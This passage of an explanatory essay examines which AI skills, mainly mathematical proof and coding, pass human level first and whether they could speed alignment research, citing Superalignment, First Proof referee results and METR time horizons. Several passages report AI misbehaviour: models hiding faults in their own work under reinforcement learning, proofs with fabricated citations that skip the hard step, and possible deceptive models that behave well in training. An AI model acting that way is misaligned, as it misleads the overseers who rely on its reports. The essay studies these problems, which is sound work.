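# Which AI Skills Become Superhuman First, and Whether They Can Be Used for AI Safety Research

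## What "superhuman" means and where the question comes from

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems reach human ability at different tasks at different times. A chess program can beat every living player but do nothing else. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can write a correct proof of a hard theorem and then miss an obvious fault in its own work. Researchers call this uneven profile "jagged". It raises the questions of which skills pass human level first, and whether people can use those skills, while others still lag, to make later and more capable AI systems safer.

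The safety question arises because developers make today's models behave well largely by having people judge the models' answers, which stops working once the answers are too hard for people to judge. By then, some AI systems may be extremely good at mathematics or at finding faults in code, and perhaps they could take over part of the judging.

### Better than whom, and within what limits

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks AI systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system roughly as capable as a person across most mental tasks.) A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "Expert" one the 90th, and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The comparison includes only people who have the skill,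 so a system that writes English is compared with adults who are literate and fluent in English.

For questions of safety, it is enough to distinguish three levels of ability. At the first, a system does a task better than the typical professional. At the second, it does the task better than the best human specialists. From here on, "superhuman" means this second level, always for a named task. At the third, the system outperforms a whole field that has years to work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines superintelligence at this third level. On virtually any task, the system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so perhaps ten times faster. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because they could otherwise build a superintelligence and use it to solve the problem. Hilton's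 *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* sets a comparable bar for mathematics. The system must formally prove or disprove, within a couple of hours, anything a mathematician could have settled in ten years.

The levels of superhuman ability are far apart. A system slightly better than the best living number theorist would contribute about as much as one more excellent number theorist, while a system at the highest level could solve a decade's worth of open problems.

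Speed, cost and reliability can each change whether a system counts as superhuman. A program that takes a month of computing to match a champion's answer is no use to somebody who needs the answer today. For monitoring an AI system while it works, a decent judgement within a second may be more useful than an excellent one next week.

Judgments about whether AI work is affordable go out of date quickly. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly gains in hardware (about 1.5 times) by gains in how efficiently models run (about 3 times) and conclude that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. This assumes that the trends hold for another decade, which is not guaranteed. Still, AI work that is possible but far too expensive usually becomes affordable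 later.

Reliability depends heavily on who checks the work. Suppose a system solves a problem on one attempt in a hundred, and each attempt costs $1. If a machine can mark an attempt right or wrong for ten cents, a correct solution costs on average 100 × $1.10, or $110. If an expert has to read every attempt for $200, the average cost is 100 × $201, or $20,100. The checker's mistakes matter too. Let *p* be the share of attempts that are right and *f* the share of wrong attempts that the checker passes. If the checker passes all the right attempts, the share of accepted work that is right is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* and *f* are both 1%, only about half of the accepted work is right, even though the checker catches 99 of every 100 wrong answers.

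A system may also perform worse in practice than on tests. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as "Expert" because it draws better than most people, though it sometimes gives hands the wrong number of fingers. They add that it may only be "Competent" when ordinary people use it, because most of them find it hard to write the instructions that produce its best work. They also leave open whether the people a system is compared with may use tools. This matters a lot, because a chess program makes a grandmaster much harder to beat.

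### Why the calculator did not help

A pocket calculator passes all of these tests. It is faster, cheaper and more reliable at arithmetic than any person. Morris and colleagues nevertheless put calculator software at Level 0, because they do not count it as AI. They place Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, at the 99th-percentile level, and Stockfish, a later chess program, at the top level. None of these did much for AI safety, except that safety researchers use computers for arithmetic.

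This is because no safety project needed better chess moves. To be useful, a skill has to supply something safety researchers lack, and they must be able to put their problem into a form the system accepts. A chess program takes board positions and a theorem prover takes precise mathematical statements, so neither can accept "this model will not deceive its users" as an input. A reader of Hilton's forecast asked what people would do with his imagined AI mathematician if they had it now at $1 a query. This is a good test, because someone who cannot write down the query could not use the system even if it were free.

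To use the answer, someone must also be able to tell whether it is right, even though they could not have produced it. And the skill should help safety work more than it helps build more powerful AI, or safety work will not gain on AI development. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) argues that the abilities needed to automate safety experiments overlap very heavily with those needed to automate AI development in general, so he does not consider it a priority to speed up that kind of automation.

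### Some terms

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It has an empirical part (running experiments on models), a mathematical part (proving statements about how AI systems learn and act), and a conceptual part (working out what to aim for and how to measure it). Oversight means judging whether an AI system's work and behaviour are acceptable, including work the judge could not have done. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. It reaches saturation when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from stated rules. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

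Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* stresses that alignment concerns what a system is trying to do. An aligned system can still fail through incompetence or help a user who is a swindler. How to divide alignment research is partly a matter of choice. Cotton-Barratt groups theory and judgement together as conceptual work, and adds a category of direct work, which is engineering particular systems to be more aligned. It is better to separate mathematics from judgement when asking which skills become superhuman first, because a machine can check a proof but has no comparable way to check a judgement.

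### From object of study to research assistant

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed that researchers practise alignment on models that were already "narrowly superhuman". She used the term for a model with more knowledge or hidden ability at some task than the people who supervise or use it, which is a weaker standard than the middle rung of the ladder. Her example was health advice from GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released the year before. GPT-3 had been trained on an enormous amount of text about symptoms and remedies, quite possibly enough to give better advice than strangers on an internet forum. But it had learned to continue a text as some random internet user might, so it did not reliably give the best advice it could.

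Cotra deliberately excluded games such as Go because a win or a loss is an exact training signal, and enough training on it draws out everything the program can do. For tasks without such a signal, such as giving health advice, she suggested a design called sandwiching, in which the model's knowledge falls between that of two groups, for instance laypeople and doctors. The researchers give the laypeople tools and AI help, and look for a way for them to train the model to the standard the doctors would have set. They use the doctors' judgement only to evaluate the result.

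One early objection was that the problem is centuries old and still unsolved. For example, when a business owner who knows no law hires a lawyer who knows the law but not what the owner wants, the contract is usually worse than one an owner with legal expertise would have written. Cotra conceded that her projects did not directly address a model that behaves well during training to deceive its makers and turns on them later.

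This proposal mainly treats the superhuman model as something to study, but a footnote considers using one as a tool. It suggests that a system superhuman at certain kinds of engineering, but still below human level at understanding and manipulating people, might reduce the risk from other AI projects before anyone had learned to supervise superhuman models in general.

Two years later the tool had become the plan. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, under its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and its head of alignment Jan Leike, to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The reasoning was short. Existing methods depend on human supervision, people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves, and so a machine researcher, run on vast amounts of computing power, should do the work. Building it would take three steps:

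1. Develop a training method that works where people struggle to judge the results, by letting AI systems help evaluate other AI systems ("scalable oversight") and by studying how a model carries what it learned under supervision over to tasks nobody can supervise.
2. Validate the resulting model with automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings.
3. Test the whole procedure by training misaligned models on purpose and confirming that the methods catch the worst of them.

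The plan required ordinary human competence across a whole research job, in very large quantity, but not superhuman skill.

OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, citing half a dozen unnamed sources, that the team never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more. One source said nobody had ever settled how to count the 20%, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. In May 2024, when the team was less than a year old, Sutskever and Leike left, and the company disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 members. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission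 alignment team* reports that OpenAI later broke up a separate mission alignment team of seven people.

None of this is much evidence about whether the idea works. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but according to the sources it never had the means to try its more ambitious ideas. The idea is still being pursued at Anthropic, a competitor that develops the Claude models, where Leike now leads alignment science. Transformer quotes him as hopeful about the "much easier" problem of building a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves to do it. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) cited the 2023 plan and tested a narrower version of it on faults that public benchmarks already measure.

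In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models "Competent" at short essays and simple coding but only "Emerging" at mathematics, which on their scale means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Expectations for mathematics rose from 2024 on, as developers used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a machine could check. Hilton, for example, forecast that vastly superhuman mathematics could precede broad automation by several years. In *Import AI 442* (January 2026), Clark announced an era of automated proof and noted that general-purpose models were replacing the specialised mathematical systems of earlier years. Some advocates now expect a period in which people can verify what models do faster than the models' capabilities grow.

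The proposal has changed since 2023, when Superalignment aimed to build an AI researcher with roughly human-level ability across all tasks. The newer hope is to use systems that are superhuman at only a few of them.

### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case for using early strengths on safety runs like this:

1. AI skills pass human level in an order, with useful stretches of time between them.
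2. Some of the skills that safety work needs are among the early ones.
3. People can trust what these systems produce.
4. Enough time remains to use the results before much more capable systems arrive.

The claim that AI skills will become superhuman at different times is the easiest to defend. Genewein and colleagues assume that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks. The order can also be a bad one, and Morris and colleagues warn of a system that acquires strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning. The length of the gaps between skills is less certain. The essay *The Problem* cites board games and protein structure prediction, where AI systems spent little or no time at the level of top human professionals before far surpassing them. Such rapid progress helps anyone waiting for an early skill to become strong, but if the remaining skills improve as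 fast once their turn comes, the gaps may be shorter than the years some people hope for.

Cotton-Barratt thinks the early skills are only some of the ones safety research needs. Running experiments is the most obvious fit for the abilities AI systems are now acquiring, but deciding what to measure is often the hardest part of the same research. He counts that decision as conceptual work, which is harder to automate because there is no reliable signal of progress. He also thinks that anyone who automated conceptual research well would be "approximately done" with alignment.

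Trust can come from checking the work or from having grounds to rely on the worker. A proof assistant can check a proof even if the system that wrote it is untrustworthy. Where no such check exists, people need grounds to rely on the system, and they do not have them yet. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, told Transformer that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive not to point out problems in their own work, since doing so would reduce their reward. Seth Herd of the Astera Institute told the same outlet that models are "better at saying things that sound right than things that are right". Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic researcher, nonetheless thinks automating alignment research will be crucial. The two middle premises are therefore in tension, because trust is easiest to establish for proofs and measurable faults and hardest for the conceptual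 work that might matter most.

Time pressure is another reason for the question. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) gives the pace of AI development as the reason to automate, since safety research has to keep up as AI begins to build itself. Anthropic also warns in its amended S-1, the filing an American company makes before it sells shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI (reproduced in the newsletter *AI #193*). Cotton-Barratt thinks the main purpose of automating experiments and direct engineering is to keep systems safe enough to avoid catastrophe until the conceptual work can be automated too, which would take less time than a full solution.

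## Mathematics: from contest problems to open conjectures

In July 2025 the best AI systems could solve most of the problems in a mathematics contest for high-school students. Sixteen months later, in November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's Claude model, published a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

Nearly all of that progress has been in proving or disproving claims that someone had already stated. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking, build the theories needed to ask them, and explain to each other why results are true. A system could be far better than people at proving claims but ordinary at these other tasks, so a single judgment of its ability in "mathematics" would be misleading.

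### Contests and benchmarks

OpenAI reports that one of its general-purpose models scored 35 out of 42 on the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result. Olympiad problems are difficult, but unlike research problems, each is guaranteed to have a known solution that a well-trained teenager can find in a few hours.

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, has 300 questions, ranging from upper-undergraduate level to ones that challenge winners of the Fields Medal, perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics. In 2025 Epoch held a competition at MIT to measure how well people do on it. Around forty outstanding undergraduates and specialists formed eight teams, which had 4.5 hours and internet access to answer 23 questions. The average team solved 19%, while OpenAI's o4-mini, then the best system on the benchmark, solved 22%. Together the teams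 solved 35%, counting every question that at least one team got right, and these included all the questions o4-mini solved. No team had a specialist in each of the four advanced subjects, and Epoch thought people might have done much better with more time. So o4-mini did about as well as capable people working under a tight time limit, which is well short of beating the best specialists.

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, so Tier 4 is now saturated.

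### The first open problems

In December 2025 the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt credited GPT-5 with solving an open problem in algebraic geometry without human help. Peer review was still pending when The Decoder reported the claim in *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*. Most specialists were not yet impressed. Alberto (2026) quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who said in January 2026 that AI systems could solve problems of about contest difficulty.

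Four months later, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*, and more slowly than *n*^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above zero. The model found an infinite family of arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, for one fixed δ above zero. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon calling the problem "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry.

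People have also used the idea in later work. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five papers that build on the disproof, one of which shows that the sum-product conjecture, also well known, fails for the real numbers.

### First Proof's second batch

First Proof, a project run by four mathematicians at Stanford, Berkeley, Texas and Harvard, counts AI systems' failures as well as their successes, whereas a company can announce only its successes. The first batch of problems, in February 2026, was informal, and nobody graded the answers. For the second batch, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers ran every system themselves and had experts referee the results.

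The ten problems came from the contributors' own research, in fields from computability theory to von Neumann algebras. Each contributor had a complete proof of at most eight pages that had never been public, and agreed not to discuss the problem with an AI system unless the provider retained no data. In April the contributors tested their candidate problems on several leading models, with a 30-minute limit. The models solved none of the ten that the organisers later used. Two other candidates dropped out because their answers followed quickly from published work. This filtering makes the set harder for AI than an ordinary sample of research questions, but the eight-page limit tends to make it easier, since many important proofs are far longer.

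Four systems took part. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was given a single prompt for each problem. The other three, ProofCouncil (mainly from ETH Zürich), Moonshot (UCLA) and Momus (Princeton), were harnesses, which are programs that call public models many times and combine the results. ProofCouncil and Moonshot ran mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, and Momus on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system had 24 hours and no human help.

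Thirty referees, three for each problem, then graded the 39 solutions, which carried random animal names instead of the systems' names. At least two referees read each solution. They could call it essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. To separate minor from major revisions, the organisers asked whether the referee would trust a competent colleague to fix the fault without anyone checking the fix. A verdict of essentially flawless or minor revisions counts as a pass.

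| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Passed | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 of 10 | $1,014 (estimate) |

ProofCouncil submitted nothing for Problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors. The organisers think it might well have passed that problem, which is why Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system "six or seven" out of ten. The Princeton team said technical faults had corrupted its run. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed as many problems as Moonshot at about a fortieth of the cost, so most of the money spent on running the harnesses brought very little improvement.

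Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. The amount of work a problem had taken people was a poor predictor of whether a system could solve it. Problem 6, in lattice theory, had taken two mathematicians four or five months, and two systems passed it, both without a significant fault. Problem 5, on a heat equation with random noise, had taken a team of specialists four to five weeks. ProofCouncil solved it by a different method and proved something slightly stronger in the process. Problem 4, in metric geometry, had taken its author, Larry Guth, only about two weeks at a third of his working time, but no system passed it.

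The referees could pass a partial answer, as they did for ProofCouncil on Problem 3. This problem concerns a weighted sum of biased coin flips, each landing heads with probability *p*. The task is to find every *p* for which the sum reaches its average with probability at least *p*. Nobody knows the complete answer. The human authors had proved that the inequality holds for every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting the question to a conjecture almost forty years old. ProofCouncil did not find that connection, but it proved the inequality for *p* = 1/*k* and for a new family, *p* = 2/*k* with *k* at least 6.

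The systems did best when a problem resembled published work. Problem 2 was a deliberately altered version of a theorem about paper Möbius bands that its author, Richard Schwartz, had published in 2025. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof. Two of them did not cite him, even though they reused his labels for points.

The failures matter more for anyone who hopes to rely on such work. On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited an earlier paper by Guth for a theorem that was essentially the one it had to prove, then deduced the answer from it. Guth's paper contains no such theorem. Referees repeatedly found solutions that explained the routine steps in great detail but skipped the hard one, sometimes with a false citation. Abouzaid told Harvard FAS that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Half of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten papers failed, and specialists were needed to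 identify them.

Nature concluded that the systems had not matched top mathematicians. That is right about reliability, but the systems compare better on breadth. The ten problems come from ten specialities, and hardly any mathematician could pass five of them in a day. The models tested were also soon out of date.

### Ten problems, then hundreds

Alberto reports that on 10 July OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra produced a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that is some fifty years old, in an hour. On 20 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture is that if a certain determinant of a polynomial map is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map undoes it. A counterexample is hard to find but easy to check, because a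 computer can calculate the determinant and confirm that two different inputs give the same output. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, thought it "highly unlikely" that Fable had found it by brute force.

On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra. They included better limits on how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions, and the first example of a non-sofic group, an algebraic object that simpler ones cannot approximate in a particular way. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find all ten solutions cost about $2,000. People then wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model translated each one into Lean. Quartz (2026) describes a 249-page manuscript and formal proofs with no unproven steps.

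The $2,000 covers only the successes. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had paid to attempt without getting a solution. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had tried and failed to solve other major problems, though without spending much on any of them. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, both already public, later proved in ordinary chats that non-sofic groups exist. If so, public models had been able to produce some of these results for a while, but nobody had asked them to.

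OpenAI first claimed that there had been no progress on the main result of any of the ten problems for at least a decade. Mathematicians objected, and OpenAI reworded its claim. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes two cases in which the proofs drew on earlier work. The sphere-packing proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016, but the manuscript presented it as original. The key step for non-sofic groups combines ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, nevertheless called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". The theorems still stand, but the criticism makes the proofs look more like careful combinations of existing ideas than conceptual leaps.

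In September OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for these problems after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. One academic, who collaborates with someone at Anthropic, suggested that OpenAI's model had used work he had not yet published, which OpenAI denies. More than two dozen Fields medallists signed an open letter opposing the companies' race to solve famous problems.

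The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, from an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a rough success rate of 9%, but one family may settle several problems or only part of one, and OpenAI published only what it judged significant.

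The result that most startled people was about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers can stray from mathematicians' estimates. The Riemann hypothesis holds that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. Mathematicians already knew that these zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, but they could exclude them only from a region near the edge of that strip, which narrowed with height. OpenAI claims in its manuscript that no zero has real part above 7/8, at any height. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that the same result from a person would be "an instant Fields Medal".

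Some of the manuscripts have no Lean proof, and OpenAI conceded that these might contain errors. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the company soon withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof. Even when there is a Lean proof, it doesn't show how the model reached the result. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, though Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the zeta-function result was an exception to the standard procedure. OpenAI published neither the prompts nor the model's name, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT advised treating such claims as unverified until others can repeat them, as Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports.

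### November 2026: who has checked what

In August Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed, though Anthropic reports that the attempt produced new results on the zeta function. On 20 November Alpöge published a proof of the full hypothesis and of a generalised version for a family of related functions. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes about six weeks of joint work in which Alpöge steered the search towards certain approaches and Claude developed the arguments, which near the end went beyond what he could follow.

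The proof is a Lean library of some 17 million lines, which no person could read through. Within a day the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of definitions and theorems, certified it. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證* (2026) and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explain how:

- Dozens of people compiled the code afresh and found no errors.
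- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matches the statement of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, so the proof does not establish something easier under the same name.
- Several separately written checkers accepted an exported copy of the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a wrong one.
- Sutherland checked all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems assume nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

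Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and has drafted an explanation for other mathematicians. The Clay Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance before it considers a prize. Its president told the BBC that these rules date from "a pre-AI era". International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was delighted by the proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI. The theorem is now about as certain as theorems get, but Maynard says no human fully understands its proof yet.

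On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture, about six hours apart. The conjecture compares two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For the table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 13-by-13 table, each has more than six billion terms. A shortcut makes the determinant easy to compute, but Valiant conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Complexity theorists write this as VP ≠ VNP and regard it as the algebraic analogue of the P versus NP question. In August, one of Astra's ten celebrated results included a lower bound of only on the order of *n*⁴/log *n* for computing the permanent with arithmetic formulas.

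Anthropic credits its 70-page paper to an internal Claude model. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that, according to the documentation, "No human mathematician has checked the proof" and Lean verifies the formal statements but not everything in the paper. The Czech site Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three independently built programs accepted Anthropic's proof in outside checks. It mentions a Lean version of OpenAI's proof but no outside check. The two proofs take different approaches, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, so they are less likely to share a mistake. The same article quotes Tom Gur of Cambridge calling the progress "unprecedented" and cautions that researchers need time to study the proofs.

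The papers that followed have less evidence to support them. On 24 November OpenAI released nine more. One claims that the fastest possible method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices, within its arithmetic model, takes a number of steps that grows as *n*^2.25. Another claims a faster version of the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. Root.cz reports Lean versions of the main claims in both. On 25 November Google's research agent, Cogentic, released six papers on subjects such as factoring whole numbers and game theory. The blogger therandomarchivist lists them in *The Machines Have Done Their Homework* but doesn't name anyone who has checked them, so for now they are Google's claims.

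### Questions, theories and explanations

The First Proof organisers think that finding good conjectures and the right definitions matters at least as much as proving things, but they have no concrete proposal for testing whether an AI system can do it. The evidence so far consists of remarks and single cases. Brown said in August that Astra was not founding new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures. By November there was a hint of something more, because many of the new results in complexity theory came from one framework based on the geometry of tensors (grids of numbers in several dimensions). Root.cz takes this as a sign that AI now creates general tools. Specialists will need to work with the framework before anyone can tell whether it is a theory in the sense mathematicians care about or a trick that happens to work several times.

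AI has done less well at explaining results. One First Proof referee said a flawless solution had its "conceptual underpinnings stripped out", though another praised a different solution as close to what a mathematician would write. After the Jacobian counterexample, Tao had a long exchange with GPT-5.6 to work out why the counterexample works. There may soon be too few people to do this explanatory work. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*, Tao shared a statement in October from the Association for Human Mathematics, which described the release of over 700 files at once as a show of power rather than scholarship.

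At the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July, a week before the ten Astra results, mathematicians argued over what work AI would leave for them. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, told Understanding AI that AI would "very shortly" become "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". Yu Deng, who also won a Fields Medal there, expected AI to help mathematicians rather than replace them. He thought people would supply new theories and frameworks while machines filled in technical details, and that people would redefine what counts as a detail as the machines improved. Many at the congress agreed with him. Mathematicians have redefined their work this way before, and any laptop now performs calculations that once counted as research.

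Some mathematicians there used AI mainly to search the literature. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis, went further and used it to fill gaps in his proofs, but only after he had his own picture of the project. Several mathematicians doubted that AI would be good at building theories. Tsimerman replied that people had also said AI could talk but would never do mathematics, and then that it could win contests but would never do research.

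Events since July favour Tsimerman on proofs, because it is hard to describe the Riemann hypothesis as a technical detail. Deng's division of labour depends on people staying ahead at ideas and frameworks, and it has not yet been refuted because nobody has a good way to measure those skills. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, told Sky News that within the year AI systems had gone from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher.

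### Where mathematics stands on the ladder

The strongest internal models of late 2026 are superhuman at proving or disproving some precisely stated conjectures. They have produced proofs that the best specialists had sought for decades. Credit for the Riemann hypothesis belongs jointly to a model and a first-rate mathematician, who chose the direction. Valiant's conjecture is a clearer example of a model's own ability if, as Anthropic states, its model made the discovery. Outsiders have confirmed the proof but not how the model arrived at it.

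AI has not yet reached the highest level, at which a system outperforms a whole field that has years to work. It has solved individual problems that the whole field could not, but it cannot yet do so on request. Hilton's standard is that a system can settle, within a couple of hours, anything a mathematician could settle in a decade. OpenAI's October model came near the time limit, averaging about three hours per success, but its published results appear to cover a minority of the 4,000 problems it tried.

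The reliability of an AI's answer depends on its form. Half of the papers ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote in June, in ordinary mathematical prose, were wrong or incomplete, and experts had to read them all to find out which. When proofs are written in Lean, a computer can reject the ones that fail, which is a large part of why November's claims deserve more trust than the same claims would have deserved in June.

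Writing mathematics that other people can learn from is a separate task. The June systems' writing ranged from unpublishable to slightly better than an average human paper, so the best systems are near the level of a typical professional and below the best professionals. Choosing questions and building theories can't be placed on the ladder yet because there is no test for them.

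## Programming and computer security

A computer can check a program almost as easily as a formal proof, by running the program on prepared cases and comparing the results with the correct ones. The tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, while a proof covers all of them, so passing is weaker evidence that the program is correct. Test results have still been good enough to train models on, and the models' coding, like their mathematics, has improved very quickly.

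### Measuring skill in human hours

The best-known measure of this progress comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group works it out:

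1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the geometric mean of their successful times counts as the task's length.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones.
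4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is *P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply the curve falls. METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 137 minutes. If *k* were 1, a value chosen for illustration, GPT-5 would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 34 minutes, 50% of those that take 137 minutes, and 20% of those that take nine hours. Its 80% horizon would be a quarter of its 50% horizon. This gap matters to anyone who wants to leave a model working alone, because someone has to catch the failures of a model that fails half the time.

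A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may always succeed on some two-hour tasks and always fail on others. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster.

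| Model | Released or tested | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | no reliable value |

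The first five values come from a table that METR (2026) published in January, when it enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. In March it corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The January revision had raised GPT-5's value from 138 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the changed tasks and random variation between runs, and partly to new testing software. The estimated growth rate also changed. Since 2019 the horizon has doubled about every seven months, but on the new tasks it doubled every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024.

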